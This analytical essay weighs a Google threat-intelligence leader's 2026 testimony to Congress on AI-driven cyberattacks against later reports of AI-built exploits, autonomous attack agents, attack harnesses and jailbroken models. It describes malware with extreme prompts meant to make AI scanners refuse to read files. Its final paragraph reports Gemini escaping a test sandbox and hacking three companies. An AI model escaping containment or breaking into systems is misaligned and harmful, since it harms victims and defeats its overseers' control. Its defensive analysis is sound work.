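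This is strong evidence that an AI model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The analysts' case for AI discovery rests partly on the type of flaw, an exception the developer had built in that contradicted the tool's own security rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, while the best language models are good at spotting them, so AI discovery is plausible but unproven. IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) noted that details of the attackers, their targets and the model were limited, so outsiders can't check much of this.

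It is also unclear how much damage GTIG prevented. Its analysts wrote only that their discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably also hindered its use.

GTIG's John Hultquist called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and told reporters there were probably many more like it. That is a guess about cases nobody has seen, but he may well be right, since a more careful criminal would have cleaned up the code and left much less to find.

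The case also weakens Joyce's argument from the previous summer that AI favours defenders because they own and control the systems. Both SQLite and the administration tool are open source, so attackers can search their code with AI just as Google does.

The May report also described an early version of the agentic attacks Joyce had been expecting. A suspected Chinese threat actor had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents moved between tools on their own and looked for weaknesses with little human oversight. GTIG did not report that they broke into either target. Most attackers were still using AI for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do. But by September, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) was describing a shift during the year from chat prompts to attacks that agents help run.

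## What has she told Congress about AI, and has it held up?

Joyce testified about AI on 4 June 2026 before the House Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees cybersecurity. She forecast that attackers might for a time find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and that AI agents would let attackers move faster than people can respond. Her forecast about AI agents has held up well, though most of the evidence comes from her own team. Her forecast about software flaws is plausible but harder to check.

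Much of the hearing was about Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic had released in April. It was so good at finding unknown flaws that Anthropic shared it with only about 50 large companies, to give them time to fix their software. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order directing officials to design a voluntary scheme for checking such models before release. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

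### What she forecast

In her written testimony, Joyce called the first danger "a deluge of vulnerabilities". She expects AI to make new software safer, because developers can use it to check code as they write. But existing software has many flaws, and attackers can use the same tools to find them. During this transition, she wrote, adversaries "may have the initiative in the short term". In earlier years she had argued that AI favoured defenders. She told Congress that it could still give them a permanent advantage, so her view changed mainly on timing.

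Her other forecast was about speed. An attacker using AI agents can go after many targets at once with little effort, while a company may need days or weeks to install an update. Joyce cited the suspected Chinese agents that GTIG had seen probing Asian technology firms. She also described APT45, a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits and built a collection of them that she thought would be impractical to manage without AI.

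In writing, Joyce was careful about what her team had seen. The criminals' exploit from May was the only case GTIG had confirmed of a threat actor developing a zero-day exploit with AI. She inferred that states had been doing significant research of this kind, and expected that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use. GTIG's John Hultquist had made a similar guess in May. Her inference is reasonable, since states have more money and skill than most criminals, but it is unconfirmed.

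Her spoken answers were less precise. She told members that criminals were "creating zero days", but her team had confirmed only one. In writing, she also said that Google had got the flaw patched "before mass exploitation could occur", but her analysts had claimed only that they might have prevented it.

### Why weaker models may be enough

Asked about Chinese models, Joyce argued that attackers don't need the newest AI. They can put a less powerful model in a good harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for a task. For example, a harness can feed a large program to the model piece by piece, run the code the model writes, return the error messages and record what has failed. A mediocre model that can test a thousand attempts may find a flaw that a better model would miss in a single attempt.

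She said the criminal behind the May exploit had built a harness and "did not have access to the models that we've been talking about". SecurityBrief UK reported that Google did not think the criminals had used Mythos. But GTIG did not name the model they used, so outsiders can't tell how weak it was.

Chris Meserole, another witness, had better evidence for her argument. In his written testimony, he described how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects in the late spring of 2025. Those models were among the best then but were well behind Mythos by the time of the hearing.

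If Joyce is right, restricting access to the newest models would help less than members hoped. Google makes such models and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Berkeley result doesn't depend on Google.

### The four-step loop

Joyce proposes automating defence too, in a continuous loop of four steps: prepare, scan and prioritise, remediate, and monitor. To prepare, an organisation has AI agents simulate an attacker and map the routes through its network, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is less urgent. Tools such as Google's CodeMender then scan code for flaws, and the system uses threat intelligence to rank them. Other agents write, test and apply patches. Since scanning code can't stop an attack already under way, the last set of agents watches for suspicious behaviour and responds to it.

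The loop is also a Google product. Joyce's footnote for it leads to the announcement of Google AI Threat Defense, a name she did not use in the body of her testimony. When GTIG published new findings in November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted them alongside the product. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* described Google as straddling both sides because it makes Gemini, which attackers misuse, and also works to stop them.

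Joyce may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to look for support from people who don't sell the remedy. She gave Congress no figures on how well the loop works. Attackers are also adapting to AI defenses. By September, GTIG had found malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code underneath.

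### Where the other witnesses agreed and differed

The best evidence for the deluge Joyce described came from Jack Cable, who used to work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and now runs Corridor, which secures AI-written code. Anthropic had reported more than 1,500 flaws found with Mythos, and by 22 May only 6 per cent had a fix. Many software makers had probably had only a few weeks to respond, so the share may have risen since. Still, the low share suggests that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

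Cable concluded that "we will not be able to patch our way out", which counts against a remedy that relies on faster patching. He would put more effort into rewriting software in languages that rule out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows. Researchers have known about these since 1972, and Mythos still finds them. Joyce also wants AI in the development process, so she and Cable differ mostly in emphasis. Cable also has a commercial interest, since Corridor's business is preventing flaws in new code.

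It is unclear how long a deluge would last. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it credited Mythos with finding, after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported one new flaw found by Mythos. Cable called the evidence mixed. The transition Joyce worries about could last much longer for some programs than for others.

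Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are six large AI developers, including Google. He agreed that the threat was real but thought nobody should have been surprised by it. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93 per cent.

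He was especially worried about distillation because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The forum's members had been so cautious about antitrust law that they had not even discussed how to counter distillation.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had the least obvious commercial interest in the subject. He said AI could be an incredible tool for cybersecurity but warned that the government could also use it to search Americans' communications. He pointed out that intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying, which is another reason flaws go unfixed and one that Joyce did not mention.

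Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Guariglia who would be responsible if an autonomous security system made a bad decision and disrupted a city's water supply. He didn't know who would be under current law. Joyce's loop would give such a system a lot of authority, but she did not discuss who would be responsible for its mistakes.

### Her answers on regulation and China

Joyce repeatedly told members of Congress that AI should be regulated, calling it "too important to not regulate" and too important not to regulate well. But she never described a rule she wanted. Her most concrete request was for cybersecurity grants to help the people who defend water, electricity and other essential services.

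Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked the whole panel whether the government's vetting of new models should be mandatory. Cable answered first and favoured keeping it voluntary, and their exchange took up the rest of Magaziner's time. Joyce did not give a view then or later in the hearing.

She was more definite about China. Asked what leverage China would gain if the world came to depend on its models, she said there was no prize for second place in the AI race and called such an outcome intolerable. The House Committee on Homeland Security also made American leadership the theme of its account of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

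Joyce was also asked about jailbroken AI, meaning models whose safeguards have been removed or bypassed. She said that criminals advertise access to such models for as little as $99 a month, though some of the offers are fake. She then described the disruption unit's operation against IPIDEA and called for more "active defense".

### What GTIG found next

The next evidence came in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions for agents. The framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

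This fits Joyce's forecast about speed but is an imperfect test of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting on activity it had tracked from April to June, so the theft may have happened before she testified, in which case her forecast partly described what was already happening.

GTIG had not yet seen a fully autonomous series of attack steps used against real targets. One China-linked group had tried to use Gemini to build a system for automating the early stages of a break-in, but had not succeeded.

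Ten weeks later, GTIG reported that attackers had crossed that line. Its analysts had found an exposed server with a system they named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explained in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compares the code of widely used software before and after an update. It works out which flaw the update repairs, writes an exploit for that flaw and launches it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Joyce had given Congress a very similar warning, that attackers would take advantage of slow patching.

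The server also held data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but GTIG did not name a group or a state. Google claims that no human took part in the intrusion itself, but a person still had to set the system up and supply the keys to the AI models, and the French focus suggests that someone also chose the targets. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*), so it is hard to judge how well it worked.

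Other attackers were using ready-made frameworks, as Joyce's argument about harnesses would predict. GTIG saw one, CAIRN, in activity against a US aerospace organisation, and a tool based on another, PentAGI, scanning organisations across Asia. Both are open source and designed for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. In late October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had already offered advice on "machine-speed intrusions" with such tools.

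The tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise, and some of the exploits fail. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

The November findings are weaker evidence for a deluge of new flaws, because exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a fix. GTIG's count of exploited zero-days is more relevant. It reached 22 in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This rise fits Joyce's forecast, but August is only one month, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI to find the flaws.

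Matthews quoted Hultquist as saying that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". If Hultquist is right, Joyce's forecast about speed is a bigger concern for most organisations than new flaws, and installing updates sooner would help them a lot.

A less prominent warning in Joyce's testimony also held up. She described UNC6780, or TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampers with the open-source software people use to connect AI models to other programs. By September, GTIG was reporting large-scale compromises by the group on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, where developers download software components. SecurityWeek also attributed the six-hour credential theft to TeamPCP, but SiliconANGLE treated the theft and the group as separate.

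### Evidence from outside Google

Otto and Matthews base their press accounts of exploit_agent on GTIG's findings, so the accounts don't independently confirm them. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* also relies on those findings, but it adds a useful comparison from Politico, which noted that earlier AI attacks often needed skilled hackers to guide the models or fix their mistakes.

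Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a separate case in which a Chinese-speaking hacker ran DeepSeek, a Chinese model, inside a framework called Hermes Agent and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. The system looked for targets and their weaknesses, obtained exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. This supports what Joyce said about harnesses and agents. But the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work, so the case is weaker evidence that agents can carry out a successful attack alone. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so its commercial interest is similar to Google's.

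The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has no such product to sell. Meserole cited its finding that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The result is good evidence of what models can do, but not of how often criminals succeed with them.

SecurityWeek doubted that either side would win, arguing that new software will always bring new flaws and that attackers will adapt, as they have since the internet began. If so, AI may well speed up both attack and defense without tipping the balance "permanently in favor of the defender", as Joyce hopes it will.

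GTIG may also find attackers' use of AI harder to track. It suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked group, has been running open models inside cloud systems it has broken into, where no AI company can read its prompts.

### What she leaves aside

Joyce's written testimony is about people misusing AI. She took no position, either in it or at the hearing, on licensing AI developers, pausing development or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. Her remark about second place suggests that she would not want the United States to slow down alone, but she was answering a question about Chinese models, so the remark is weak evidence of her view on a pause.

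She came closest to the subject of control when she advised on protecting the software around AI models. She wrote that organisations should keep agents in separate environments and not let them raise their own permissions or contact untrusted networks.

This may be partly because her job is to track attackers, and members mostly asked her about them. The law firm Pillsbury noticed that policymakers were increasingly interested in practical questions, such as where models come from and what systems they can access.

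In *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that Gemini had escaped its testing environment and broken into three other companies' systems earlier in the year. Neither Joyce nor GTIG appears to have commented on it publicly.
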